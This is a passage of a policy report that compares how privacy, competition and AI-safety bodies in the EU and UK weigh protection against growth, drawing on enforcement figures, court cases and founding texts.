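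OpenAI appealed, and in March 2026 a court in Rome annulled both the fine and the campaign. It held that the Italian authority had lost the right to decide the case, because the Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its European base in February 2024, nine months before the Italian decision. The Italian authority argued that the one-stop shop should not apply to breaches that were already over by then. The court rejected this because it would have had to examine the breaches to determine which authority had the power to do so. It did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR.

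The court's legal reasoning is tidy, but the result is awkward because a company can change its regulator during a case by opening an office elsewhere. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* treats the ruling as proof of a structural weakness. OpenAI's motives are less clear than that headline suggests. The company set up its Irish entity six days before the Italian ban, so the ban cannot have prompted the move, and the court made no finding on intent.

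Italy's temporary ban achieved more than its fine. The ban led to changes in the product within weeks, while the fine took 20 months to prepare and did not stand. Other authorities that had opened cases against OpenAI had already passed their files to Ireland.

### Training AI on personal data in Ireland

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) relies much more on negotiation. In June 2024 Meta paused its plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts after the DPC asked it to. That August the DPC took X to court over the data used to train its Grok chatbot, and X agreed to stop using some of it.

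The DPC then asked the European Data Protection Board for a common position. The board replied in December 2024 that a company may be able to train AI without people's consent if it has a "legitimate interest". The company must have a lawful purpose and need the data for it, and people's rights must not outweigh the company's interest. Meta changed its plans and began training in May 2025. The DPC had meanwhile opened a formal inquiry into whether X's use of public posts for Grok was lawful, and was still gathering information at the end of 2025.

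Most of the Data Protection Commission's (DPC's) work on AI happens outside formal inquiries. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes its supervision as a voluntary "quasi-regulatory sandbox", in which companies discuss products with officials before launch. The DPC had 352 such contacts with multinational technology companies in 2025 and started 57% of them itself.

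This approach has produced some significant results. In November 2026 X confirmed that it had stopped training AI on information about other people that its AI agent, Grok Bot, had collected, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026). On 4 December the Data Protection Commission announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) that several companies had dropped plans to train models on private emails and direct messages that people opened up to AI agents. The other people in those conversations would probably never have known that their messages were being used.

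A formal inquiry would almost certainly have taken years to achieve this. But the DPC did not name the companies or publish the terms, so outsiders cannot check whether the companies keep their promises, and competitors have no decision to show them where the limits are. Agreements like these also depend on companies believing that the DPC would otherwise use its formal powers, and slow cases and uncollected fines weaken that belief.

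### Do the authorities neglect innovation?

Many business groups and politicians think that privacy authorities give too little thought to what their decisions cost. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, said in September 2025 that the GDPR had raised the cost of data for European companies by about 20% compared with American ones. Much of that cost comes from rules the authorities have no power to waive, so the figure is a serious criticism of the law but weaker evidence about the authorities. The 11 months that Meta waited to train its models are a better example of a burden that an authority influenced.

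The authorities reply that the GDPR already requires them to be proportionate. Under its preamble, data protection is not an absolute right, and authorities must balance it against others, including the freedom to run a business. They do this, for example, when they apply the legitimate-interest test. In its annual report, the Data Protection Commission said that innovation and regulation "can and must co-exist".

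Proportionality rebuts the charge that authorities must ignore innovation, but it does not resolve the complaint about delay. It limits what an authority can do to a company without requiring the authority to reply quickly when a company wants to know whether its new product is legal. The Irish authority offers that help anyway through its supervision work, as a regulator with an innovation objective would, even though its mandate does not mention innovation.

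### Changing the rules instead of the objective

Britain has added innovation to its privacy regulator's duties, whereas the EU is rewriting the rules that its authorities apply. The European Commission proposed these changes in November 2025 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The part that postponed deadlines in the EU's AI Act is in force, but the changes to the GDPR are not.

Member states agreed their position on those changes on 21 October 2026. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that a new article would explicitly let companies rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI systems. Many companies already do this, but its legality is disputed. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states would also allow some use of sensitive data in AI training, with safeguards. They rejected the Commission's plan to narrow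 the definition of personal data, which would have put some information outside the GDPR. The European Data Protection Board had also opposed it.

These changes would probably affect enforcement more than an innovation objective would. An authority with a duty to consider innovation could still decide that a company had no legal basis for training its model. The new article would make that finding harder to reach, even if the authority cared little about innovation. noyb's *AI* (2026) makes a similar objection, calling the member states' text a "digital expropriation" of Europeans for the benefit of AI companies. That is an overstatement if the balancing test survives, because people's rights could still outweigh a company's interest.

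The European Parliament has not agreed its own position. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that its political groups were still far apart in early October. KIberblick expects the Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. It must then negotiate a final text with the member states.

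## The British privacy regulator after innovation joined its duties

Britain kept the GDPR in its own law when it left the EU, so its privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), at first had much the same mandate as the European authorities. In 2025 Parliament gave the ICO a new objective and a duty to consider innovation. Because the change took effect on a known date, researchers can compare enforcement before and after it, but the latest annual figures cover only about seven months under the new clause.

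### What the 2025 Act changed

Under the Data Protection Act 2018, the Information Commissioner had to have regard to the importance of an "appropriate level of protection" for personal data, taking account of the interests of individuals, organisations and the public. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made this a principal objective. The commissioner must now secure that level of protection and promote public trust in how organisations use data, according to VinciWorks' *Key provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act coming into force* (2025).

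The Act also requires the commissioner to have regard to certain matters when they seem relevant to a decision. Clifford Chance's *What you need to know about the Data (Use and Access) Act* (2025) lists five: innovation, competition, the fight against crime, public and national security, and the possibility that children understand the risks less well than adults.

Formally, data protection gained more than innovation did, because it became an objective rather than just something to consider. But the duty to consider innovation applies more broadly than the FCA's growth objective. It applies when the ICO carries out its data protection functions, according to the government's *Data (Use and Access) Act factsheet* (2025), and those functions include deciding whether to fine a company.

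The ICO must also publish a strategy for meeting its duties. In June 2026 it was still working on one to replace its existing plan, according to its *Performance and Impact Report Q4 2025/26* (2026). An earlier bill, which failed to pass before the 2024 election, would have let ministers set strategic priorities for the regulator, but the 2025 Act left that power out.

The Act took effect in stages. The dates below come from Magrath's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, the ICO's *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026) and DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

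| Date | What took effect |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | The principal objective, the matters to consider and the duty to publish a strategy |
| 5 February 2026 | Most of the remaining changes to data protection law |
| 19 June 2026 | A requirement for organisations to have their own complaints procedure |
| 30 September 2026 | The replacement of the ICO by the Information Commission, which has a board but the same role and powers |

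The ICO had been considering innovation for years. It was already subject to the growth duty, and one of the four objectives in its 2022 strategy was to "empower responsible innovation and sustainable economic growth". Clifford Chance thought the ICO was largely having regard to the five matters before the law required it to.

### Enforcement fell before the clause took effect

The figures for 2023/24 and 2024/25 come from the ICO's annual report (2025). Those for 2025/26 come from *The ICO at a turning point* (Bishop, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2026) and *Objective 1* (ICO, 2026), a chapter of the ICO's next annual report.

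| Year to the end of March | 2023/24 | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of data breach reports that led to an investigation | 6% | 3% | 2% |
| Reprimands | 31 | 9 | 7 |
| Data protection enforcement notices | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Data protection fines | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Total of those fines | £13.1 million | £3.8 million | £32.4 million |
| Fines for unlawful marketing calls and messages | 26 | 9 | 10 |

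The sharpest fall was in new investigations of all kinds, from 375 in 2022/23 to 329 in 2023/24 and 77 in 2024/25. The clause did not cause this fall directly, because it took effect almost five months after the 2024/25 year ended. Staff could have anticipated the clause, since successive bills before Parliament had included similar wording since 2022. The ICO's simpler explanation is that it introduced a new process for choosing the cases with the most impact on the public.

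Part of the fall may also come from how the ICO classifies its work. It concluded 43 investigations under the GDPR in 2024/25, down from 285, but the cases it called "incidents" rose from 80 to 204. The two categories together fell by 32%, compared with 85% for investigations alone.

The count of enforcement notices needs a similar correction. In *Does the Information Commissioner Empower You through Information and Action?*, Erdos (2024) found that nine of the ten notices in 2023/24 went to Serco Leisure and its associated organisations over the same biometric monitoring. If those nine count as one, the ICO's total was two in 2023/24, none in 2024/25 and two in 2025/26.

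These are small numbers for a regulator with the equivalent of 1,050 full-time staff, even allowing for those who work on freedom of information. France's CNIL, with fewer than a third as many people, imposed 87 sanctions in 2024. David Erdos, a law professor at Cambridge, doubts that resources are the problem. In *The UK Information Commissioner's Annual Report 2024/25* (2025), he mainly blames the ICO's internal culture, weak accountability to complainants and a commissioner who was publicly sceptical of fines. He also sees government pressure for growth as an influence.

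Fines rose steeply in the year the clause took effect. The ICO fined Reddit £14.47 million for using children's data unlawfully and the outsourcing company Capita £14 million after a cyber-attack. Together, these fines made up 88% of the year's £32.4 million total, about £30 million of which came after 20 August 2025. The rise is weak evidence that the clause made the ICO tougher, because Capita's breach dated from 2023 and the ICO was investigating Reddit before the Act passed. Some of the fines may never be paid, since £18.3 million of the year's total was under appeal in July 2026, according to MLex's *UK regulator issued nearly £34m in data protection fines in 2025-2026* (2026).

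The fines are some evidence that a duty to consider innovation did not quickly make the ICO lenient with technology companies. The same list of duties also gives it a reason to be strict, and the ICO says its work on children's privacy "aligns with one of our secondary duties".

### Reprimands for public bodies

The ICO made its best-documented change of enforcement policy without any new law. In mid-2022, a few months after John Edwards became commissioner, the regulator began a two-year trial of mostly reprimanding public bodies instead of fining them. A reprimand is a published criticism with no legal force. Computer Weekly reported Edwards's argument that fining a public body punishes the victims of a breach a second time, through "reduced budgets for vital services".

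The ICO still fines public bodies in the worst cases, but much smaller amounts than it would fine a private company. In 2024 it fined the Police Service of Northern Ireland £750,000 for exposing the details of its entire workforce, and said a private company would have faced a £5.6 million fine.

Edwards's argument has some force, because a fine on a hospital mostly moves public money from patients to the Treasury. But the argument does not explain why the ICO so rarely used enforcement notices, which can require a hospital to fix its systems without taking money from it.

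Critics say the policy has made public bodies careless. Open Rights Group's *Information Commissioner's Performance* (2025) cites the ICO's review, which found that the average number of reported breaches rose by 11% after the policy began, and complaints about public bodies by 8%. But breach reports from all sectors rose by 28% in 2023/24 alone, and data protection complaints by 18%, so the public sector may have done no worse than anyone else. Reports can also rise because organisations admit more of their mistakes. The ICO kept the policy after the trial, and in November 2025 it published clearer definitions of which bodies the policy covers and when it may fine them.

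### The Afghan data breach

In February 2022 an official at the Ministry of Defence emailed a spreadsheet outside the government's secure systems. It held the details of almost 19,000 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain after the Taliban takeover, many of whom had worked with British forces. The breach put up to 100,000 people at risk, including applicants' relatives. A court order kept it secret until July 2025.

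When the order was lifted, the ICO said it planned no formal action. This was hard to reconcile with its treatment of a much smaller breach. In December 2023 it had fined the same ministry £350,000 for emails that exposed fewer than 300 Afghans. Edwards had said then that it was necessary "to apply the full sanctions of the law" to breaches that put lives at risk.

The ICO says it oversaw the ministry's own investigation and was assured by the ministry that it had taken the necessary steps to prevent a repeat. It calls the case challenging because of the court order and the highly classified information, and has since reviewed which staff need higher security clearance. These are good reasons for a slow and discreet investigation, but weaker ones for having no formal investigation, especially once the breach was public. According to the Open Rights Group letter, the ICO also failed to record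 how it reached its decision, which makes the decision hard to check.

The ICO announced its position five weeks before its new duties took effect, so the duty to consider innovation cannot explain that position. However, a similar decision would now be easier to defend, because the new duties require the ICO to consider national security.

### "Collapse in enforcement activity"

On 21 November 2025, more than 70 campaign groups, academics and lawyers wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. They alleged a "collapse in enforcement activity" at the ICO and asked for an inquiry. The Afghan decision was their main example, but they also said that enforcement against private companies was becoming rare.

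The figures for 2024/25, the latest available when the claim was made, support most of it. Investigations, reprimands, notices and fines had all fallen. By March 2026, "collapse" was still a fair description of reprimands but not of fines, which rose from two in 2024/25 to eight in 2025/26.

The ICO defends its approach in its 2025/26 annual report, saying that its interventions work best and fastest when they create certainty about the rules and build organisations' ability to comply. Its best evidence is a campaign on cookies, whose results would not show up in a count of fines. By May 2026, 99% of the 1,000 most visited British websites passed the ICO's compliance checks, and the ICO had sent preliminary enforcement notices to 20 that did not.

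For public bodies, the ICO relies on an agreement it signed with the government in January 2026. The government promised training for all civil servants, an annual public statement on its compliance and a dedicated team to set common standards. The agreement may prevent more breaches than a fine would, but unlike an enforcement notice, it depends on ministers keeping their promises.

### The Delo judgment

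When the ICO takes no action on a complaint, the person who made it has little chance of forcing it to act. The leading case is Delo, which the Court of Appeal decided in October 2023. Ben Delo had asked the payments company Wise for a copy of his personal data, and he complained to the ICO when Wise withheld some of it. The ICO read the correspondence, concluded that Wise had probably complied with the law and closed the case without seeing the withheld material.

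The court rejected Delo's argument that the ICO had to decide whether Wise had broken the law. It held that the ICO has a broad discretion over how far to investigate a complaint, and that the outcome it gives the complainant can be a provisional view. Anyone who wants a definite ruling can sue the company directly, though few people can afford to as easily as Delo.

The EU's Court of Justice has been stricter, both in the Land Hessen case and in a December 2023 ruling that national courts must fully review an authority's decision on a complaint. British courts do not have to follow either ruling. The 2025 Act may widen the gap, because a regulator with five more matters to consider has more grounds for not acting on a complaint.

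The ICO is now using its discretion on a much larger scale. It received 76,743 data protection complaints in 2025/26, 81% more than the year before. It answered 85% of complaints within 90 days in 2023/24, 30% in 2024/25 and 27% in 2025/26. As Erdos points out, complaints rose by only 6.5% in 2024/25, so demand does not explain the first and largest drop. The ICO says it also could not fill vacancies.

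The ICO's solution is to sort complaints by harm and concentrate on the worst. Under the plan it consulted on in 2025, it would only record many of the others for information, according to the Open Rights Group letter. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports that by June 2026 critics were calling the new system a "digital bin" and threatening legal action. Delo does not clearly protect the ICO against such a challenge, because in that case it had at least read the complaint and formed a view on whether the company had complied.

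### Promises on growth

In March 2025, after the prime minister asked regulators for ideas to support growth, the ICO made five commitments:

- a statutory code of practice on AI
- free data protection training for small businesses
- a scheme that would let companies test new products with temporary exemptions from specific rules
- a review of the consent rules for online advertising
- simpler transfers of data abroad

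The advertising review is the clearest case of concern for growth affecting enforcement. Websites generally need consent before they can use cookies to show adverts. In July 2025 the ICO asked for views on which kinds of advertising posed so little risk to privacy that it might stop enforcing this rule against them. In its letter, the Open Rights Group accuses the ICO of treating its duty to promote growth and innovation as grounds to tolerate breaches of the law. The ICO has since advised the government on changing the rule. This is a more open way of achieving the same thing, because Parliament can debate the change.

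The ICO began this work before the innovation clause took effect, so the older growth duty and a ministerial steer were enough to prompt it. It estimates that the activities it examined for its latest report on helping business were worth up to £233 million to companies over five years, but it has no similar estimate for the people whose data it protects.

The ICO's performance measures for its new objective also do not show whether personal data is any safer. They track whether people know their rights and have confidence in the ICO, and whether organisations think the ICO is clear about the law and reduces their costs. The share of organisations that agree it reduces their costs rose from 31% to 38% in two years, while the public's awareness of its rights only rose from 14% to 16%.

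### Negotiating with AI developers

The ICO already preferred to negotiate with AI companies before 2025. In October 2023 it threatened to stop Snap from offering its My AI chatbot in Britain because Snap had not properly assessed the risks to children. Snap improved its assessment, and the ICO closed the case in May 2024 without a penalty.

The regulator has continued in the same way under the new clause. It sent written questions to the developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most chatbots. By the spring of 2026 it was discussing its remaining concerns with them and expected to finish soon afterwards. On 31 March 2026 it published draft guidance on automated decisions, after the 2025 Act relaxed the rules on them. The promised code of practice on AI was still unfinished when Bishop and colleagues reviewed the annual report.

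The main exception is a formal ICO investigation, announced in early 2026, into Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. It covers whether Grok used personal data lawfully and had adequate safeguards against using it to produce harmful, manipulated content. Edwards will not decide the case because he resigned in June 2026, during an independent workplace investigation. The Information Commission has since taken over under an interim chief executive.

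## The British competition authority: a change of behaviour without a change of objective

Parliament gave the ICO new duties in 2025. In the same year, ministers replaced the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers, acts against cartels and enforces consumer law. They also told the CMA to support growth and investment but did not change its objective, so a new objective cannot explain any change in its behaviour that year.

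### The same duty since 2013

Under section 25 of the *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013* (2013), the CMA must "seek to promote competition", in Britain and abroad, "for the benefit of consumers". Parliament has not changed that wording, though in 2021 it excluded some of the CMA's work on trade within the United Kingdom from the duty, according to *The Competition and Markets Authority* (2021). Parliament later added a duty to have regard to the need to act "as soon as reasonably practicable". The added duty might speed up decisions, but it gives the CMA no reason to investigate fewer companies.

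The law leaves the CMA a lot of choice over which mergers to investigate. Companies do not have to notify it of a deal, but it can call in any deal that meets certain legal tests, and its objective gives very little guidance on which ones to call in. It starts with a short phase 1 investigation. If that raises serious concerns and the companies do not offer a good enough remedy, such as selling part of the business, an in-depth phase 2 follows. Members of an independent panel must then decide whether the merger is likely to reduce competition substantially.

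### A new chair and a ministerial steer

The CMA angered ministers in April 2023 by blocking Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision. Jeremy Hunt, then chancellor, publicly told regulators to understand their wider responsibilities for growth. Eben and Reader (2025), in *The big growth reset in competition law*, describe how the government then considered reorienting the CMA's duties towards growth, much as earlier ministers had threatened to change Ofgem's. The government settled for issuing a ministerial steer instead.

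The CMA had begun to change before Labour replaced its chair. In her speech *Driving growth*, CMA chief executive Cardell (2024) listed four concerns that businesses had raised about merger reviews: proportionality, predictability, process and pace. She also promised to review the CMA's approach to remedies. The next day, the law firm Linklaters wrote in *Pro-growth merger control* that this was the clearest public signal so far of a change of tone on mergers.

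A month later the CMA received the prime minister's letter asking regulators for ideas on growth. Its reply largely repeated its draft annual plan, and ministers reportedly found it "particularly disappointing". About a week later the chair, Marcus Bokkerink, left in what was officially a resignation. Rachel Reeves, the chancellor, said he had a "different strategic approach" from the government, according to Alliance News' *UK CMA boss stepped down over "different approach", says chancellor* (2025). His interim replacement was Doug Gurr, who used to run Amazon's British business.

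On 13 February 2025, Cardell (2025) turned her four themes into commitments in *New CMA proposals to drive growth, investment and business confidence*. The CMA would aim to cut its discussions with companies before a formal review from an average of 65 working days to 40, and the time it takes to clear simple phase 1 cases from 35 working days to 25. The government published a draft steer the same day.

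The final version, the UK government's *Strategic steer to the Competition and Markets Authority* (2025), followed in May. In it, the government asks the CMA to consider prioritising "pro-growth and pro-investment interventions" wherever it has discretion, and to avoid duplicating the work of foreign authorities. The steer is not binding. The CMA is expected only to have regard to it, as Greenberg Traurig's *UK Government's 2025 Strategic Priorities for the CMA* explains.

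### Fewer merger investigations

The figures below come from the CMA's *Annual merger investigation outcomes* (2026), except for the percentages, which follow from them.

| Calendar year | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mergers considered, formally or informally | 848 | 1,037 | 881 |
| Investigated at phase 1 | 56 | 38 | 39 |
| Share of considered mergers investigated | 6.6% | 3.7% | 4.4% |
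| Investigated at phase 2 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Cleared at phase 2 with remedies | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Blocked | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Abandoned during phase 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The largest fall came in 2024, before the new chair and the new steer, but figures for financial years suggest a second fall afterwards. The CMA opened 54 phase 1 cases in 2023/24, 41 in 2024/25 and 32 in 2025/26, the fewest in 20 years, according to Global Legal Post's *United Kingdom market insights*. The number of phase 1 cases that raised significant concerns, and so led to a special meeting with the companies, fell faster, from 32 to 20 to 7.

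The CMA also blocked fewer deals than the table suggests. The only one it blocked in 2025 was the betting company Spreadex's purchase of Sporting Index. It had first blocked that deal in 2024, and it reached the same result after a tribunal sent the case back. The first new deal it blocked under Gurr was the caterer Aramark's purchase of Entier, in January 2026.

Companies now have a better chance of getting a merger cleared by negotiating remedies with the CMA. Compass Lexecon's *UK Mergers* (2026) counts six deals that the CMA cleared with remedies in 2025, most of them at phase 1. The consultancy also found the process more open, although the CMA's written decisions had become shorter and less detailed. The government also credits the CMA with faster decisions, but *The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (2026) give no figures for the time companies have saved.

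### Google, Apple and consumer law

The CMA gained two sets of powers in 2025, and it has used them very differently.

Since January 2025 the CMA has been able to give the largest technology companies "strategic market status" in a particular activity and then impose binding rules on how they behave. It has designated Google's search business and the mobile platforms of Google and Apple. For the mobile platforms, however, it proposed to accept informal commitments instead of binding rules, according to Macfarlanes' *Confirmation of CMA permanent Chair highlights the political tightrope* (2026). Gurr told MPs that this was quicker, and that the CMA could still take stricter measures if the companies did not keep their commitments.

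That is a reasonable way to start, but the CMA has fewer people to follow it up. It planned to have 200 staff working on digital markets, but by early 2026 it had 62, 16% fewer than when the powers took effect. It has been firmer on search. In June 2026 it ordered Google to credit sources better in its AI search results and to let publishers opt out, according to a headline on NewsNow's *Competition and Markets Authority news* page.

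The CMA's consumer enforcement has grown. Since April 2025 it has been able to fine companies for breaking consumer law without going to court. Cochrane (2026), in *Direct consumer enforcement*, reports that the CMA opened 20 investigations in 18 months, including cases against Ryanair and Microsoft. In the last six of those months it imposed more than £11.8 million in fines. The steer had encouraged this work, on the grounds that consumers spend more when they trust companies. The CMA became more lenient on mergers, where investors had complained, but tougher on consumer law, where it had a new power and ministers' approval.

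### Other possible causes

The CMA considered slightly more mergers in 2025 than in 2023 but investigated 30% fewer, so a shortage of deals does not explain the fall in investigations. Compass Lexecon reaches the same conclusion and says that the CMA no longer calls in some deals it would once have investigated.

A higher threshold may explain part of the earlier fall. By November 2024 the CMA had doubled its limit for markets too small to be worth a full investigation, from £15 million to £30 million. The CMA made this decision itself, while Bokkerink was still chair.

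Court defeats probably mattered less. Compass Lexecon puts a company's chance of winning a judicial review of a merger decision at about one in four, and a company that wins usually gets a second decision by the same panel. The Spreadex case shows how little a company can gain from a second decision.

Staff cuts explain the slow digital cases better than they explain the drop in merger investigations, which had already fallen before the cuts. The CMA's staff had nearly doubled in ten years before budget limits forced it to cut back. But a smaller authority does have to be more selective, and it may favour informal commitments because they take less work than binding rules.

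The new chair is also only a partial explanation. Cardell remained chief executive throughout, and Gurr acknowledged in the CMA's *Competition that drives growth and investment* (2025) that she had announced the four themes before he arrived. The law also bars the CMA's board members from taking part in phase 2 merger decisions, so replacing the chair could not directly change the result of one of those cases, but everyone at the CMA could see from it what ministers wanted.

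Eben and Reader doubt that the steer caused a major change of direction and think it mostly accelerated reforms already under way. This fits the figures, but politics may still have had a substantial effect, because ministers had been pressing the CMA about growth since 2023.

### Too tough before, or too timid now?

Many business lawyers think the CMA needed correcting. The law firm Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority merger outcome statistics* argues that companies felt pressured into offering remedies at phase 1, even when the CMA's case was weak, because phase 2 took so long. Compass Lexecon recalls a period when CMA officials were so sceptical that even some companies whose deals were cleared at phase 2 felt "treated like a criminal".

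*Tough on mergers, or just misunderstood*, by Frontier Economics, reports that 16% of the CMA's merger investigations between 2020 and 2024 ended with the deal blocked or abandoned, compared with 2% at the European Commission. This comparison is unfair to the CMA because companies must notify the Commission of any large enough deal, harmless or not, while the CMA picks out the deals that worry it and so will object to a larger share of them. In one year it opened 54 investigations, compared with 266 in France and about 800 in Germany.

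The complaint about global deals is stronger. The CMA sometimes blocked mergers between foreign companies that had no obvious connection to Britain, and it was reluctant to accept promises about future behaviour as a remedy. A company planning a worldwide merger had good reason to find its decisions unpredictable.

Critics of the government worry more about independence. When he left, Bokkerink warned that competition authorities must not become "vulnerable to short-term expediency or vested interests", Retail Week reported. William Kovacic and John Vickers, who once ran competition authorities in America and Britain, wrote that investors care about planning, tax and energy, and that "soft-pedalling competition policy won't help".

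MPs on the Business and Trade Committee approved Gurr's permanent appointment in February 2026 but had similar concerns. They asked ministers to reaffirm the CMA's independence in individual cases and to say that growth must not come at the expense of competition. Gurr has reportedly withdrawn from any decision on whether to investigate Amazon under the digital powers.

The steer says that the CMA must act independently, and nobody has shown that a minister decided a particular case. The greater risk is that officials avoid cases they expect ministers to dislike. Outsiders would struggle to detect this, because there is no effective way to challenge a decision not to investigate a merger. Whether a fall in the number of investigations is welcome or damaging depends on whether the missing cases were harmless. Finding out would require studying what happened to prices and choice after the deals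 that the CMA let through.

### If Parliament had added a clause

In the 15 months after January 2025, the CMA opened fewer merger cases, raised significant concerns in far fewer of them and negotiated with Apple and Google instead of imposing rules. It did all this without a growth objective. If Parliament had given it one in January 2025, most people would have wrongly credited the objective with these changes.

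The CMA had changed course before under the same statutory wording, which allowed both a tough merger policy and a lenient one. Dubowitz and Pritchard (2026), in *Merger outcomes before and after the 'CMA reset'*, examined the 344 most significant merger cases since 2003 and found that intervention rose sharply from 2018, then fell sharply in 2024 and 2025. They attribute the rise mainly to a shift in thinking about technology companies that bought young rivals. Andrea Coscelli, who ran the CMA at the time, also remembers senior ministers asking for more intervention after the Brexit vote.

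Even the CMA's account of its purpose has changed. The statute requires it to promote competition for consumers' benefit, but its *Competition and Markets Authority* web page now describes "a clear end goal – economic growth and household prosperity". Cardell told MPs that she saw "no tension" between the mandate and growth, according to City AM's *Growth mandate won’t harm consumers, says competition watchdog*. Competition often helps growth, so the CMA could adopt the government's language without breaking the statute.

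The CMA's change of behaviour without a new objective weakens the evidence from regulators that did receive a new clause. The FCA got the same letter as the CMA in December 2024. Reeves later said that its chief executive had responded positively, "and that's why we reappointed him". Attributing the FCA's reforms to its growth objective therefore requires explaining why they would not have happened anyway, given Bokkerink's recent removal as CMA chair.

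The CMA's change of behaviour does not prove that objective clauses have no effect. Its duty to promote competition was already close enough to growth for ministers to pursue growth through it, and a nuclear regulator's duty to protect the public might be harder to reinterpret. Ministers also need some power over the regulator. They choose the CMA's chair, whereas European privacy law protects the heads of privacy authorities from early removal. And a policy that depends on ministers' wishes can end when they leave office, while a clause stays in force until Parliament repeals it.

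### Plans to change the law

The government now wants to put some of the changes into law. It began consulting in January 2026, and in May it announced a Competition Reform Bill. The bill would clarify which mergers the CMA can review and limit most of its reviews of whole markets to between 18 and 24 months. The government's summary does not mention a new objective.

A second consultation, in July, covered cartels and court claims for damages. Its proposals include protecting companies that report a cartel from being sued for damages, according to Clifford Chance's *The UK government's proposed competition law reforms* (2026).

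The CMA supports the vast majority of the January proposals, but it opposed one that would have required ministers to approve changes to its main guidance. The consumer group Which? (2026) thought several proposals lacked evidence.

The most important proposal for the CMA's independence is to abolish the panel that decides phase 2 cases. The board or its committees would take over, and at least half the members of each committee would be non-executive board members or outside experts, according to Ashurst. The government argues that this would clarify who is accountable, and promises safeguards to keep decisions independent of ministers. But Paul Weiss' *UK government consults on sweeping reforms to the mergers and markets regimes* points out that past governments used the panel to justify limiting companies' rights of appeal, and those limits would remain. Because the board would have a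 direct role in merger decisions, a minister who replaced the chair could also influence those decisions much more than in 2025.

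## What the founding texts of AI safety institutes and AI regulators say

British ministers could not change the CMA's objective without Parliament, so they replaced its chair instead. They have more freedom with the AI Security Institute, because no Act of Parliament sets out its purpose. The institute tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. It was the first of the AI safety institutes, public bodies that study advanced AI and usually cannot compel or punish developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar bodies in ten other countries.

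The table compares the main texts as they stood in early December 2026. It includes the first regulators with legal powers over frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time.

| Body | Legal basis | Stated purpose | Ranking of aims | Powers over developers | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | No Act; part of the Cabinet Office | Give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI | Single aim | None | Cabinet Office ministers |
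| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | No Act of its own; set up by the Commerce Department | Be industry's main government contact for testing and research | None | None | Commerce secretary |
| EU AI Office | Commission decision of 2024 and the AI Act | Under the AI Act: a better internal market, wider use of trustworthy AI, a high level of protection, and innovation | None | Demand documents, test models, restrict or recall them, impose fines | European Commission |
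| Korean AI Safety Institute | AI Basic Act | Protect people's lives, bodies and property, and maintain trust in AI | None | None, but the science ministry can order corrections and impose small fines | Science ministry |
| Japanese AI Safety Institute | Government decision of 2024 | Develop ways to evaluate AI safety | None | None | A government IT agency and a council of ministries |
| California's Office of Emergency Services and attorney general | SB 53 | Transparency about catastrophic risks | None | Collect incident reports; sue for up to $1 million per violation | Governor; voters |
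| New York's AI office and attorney general | RAISE Act | Transparency and oversight of large frontier developers | None | Collect reports and make rules; sue for up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | Superintendent of financial services; voters |

None of these texts sets a priority between safety and growth. The British institute's aim is the most purely protective, but it has no powers. The European Commission, which has the strongest powers, must also support innovation.

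### Britain's institute has one aim and no powers

The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that the new institute's mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI. The institute would not be a regulator, declare any system "safe" or take responsibility for decisions to release one. Now called the AI Security Institute, it describes its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks.

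The institute comes close to having a single mandate, which is safety. The founding paper says safer AI is likely to encourage adoption, but it gives the institute no duty to promote adoption. The institute seldom has to choose between safety and growth, because it does not decide whether a company may release a model, and developers do not have to act on its findings.

In July 2025 an MP asked whether ministers would give the AI Security Institute statutory powers. Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the government that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, but did not say whether the institute would get those powers.

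The institute therefore depends on companies' goodwill to see their models. In June 2026 a minister told the Lords that it was among only a handful of organisations to test Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By September the Financial Times was reporting that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. In October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, after the UK government had worked with developers and the US government. The institute's mission did not change during this time, so its access seems to have depended on the companies and perhaps on the US government.

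In July 2026 the prime minister moved the institute from the science department to the Cabinet Office, alongside a new AI Taskforce, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* says the taskforce exists partly to use AI to boost growth. The institute now works for ministers who promote AI, though it has no duty to do so itself.

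The move has not so far stopped the institute from issuing public warnings. On 30 November 2026 it published a letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). In it, the institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. This is only modest evidence of independence, because Burnham had asked for the letter to be published and was using it to support his own call for international rules. Publishing a warning that ministers wanted to keep private would be stronger evidence.

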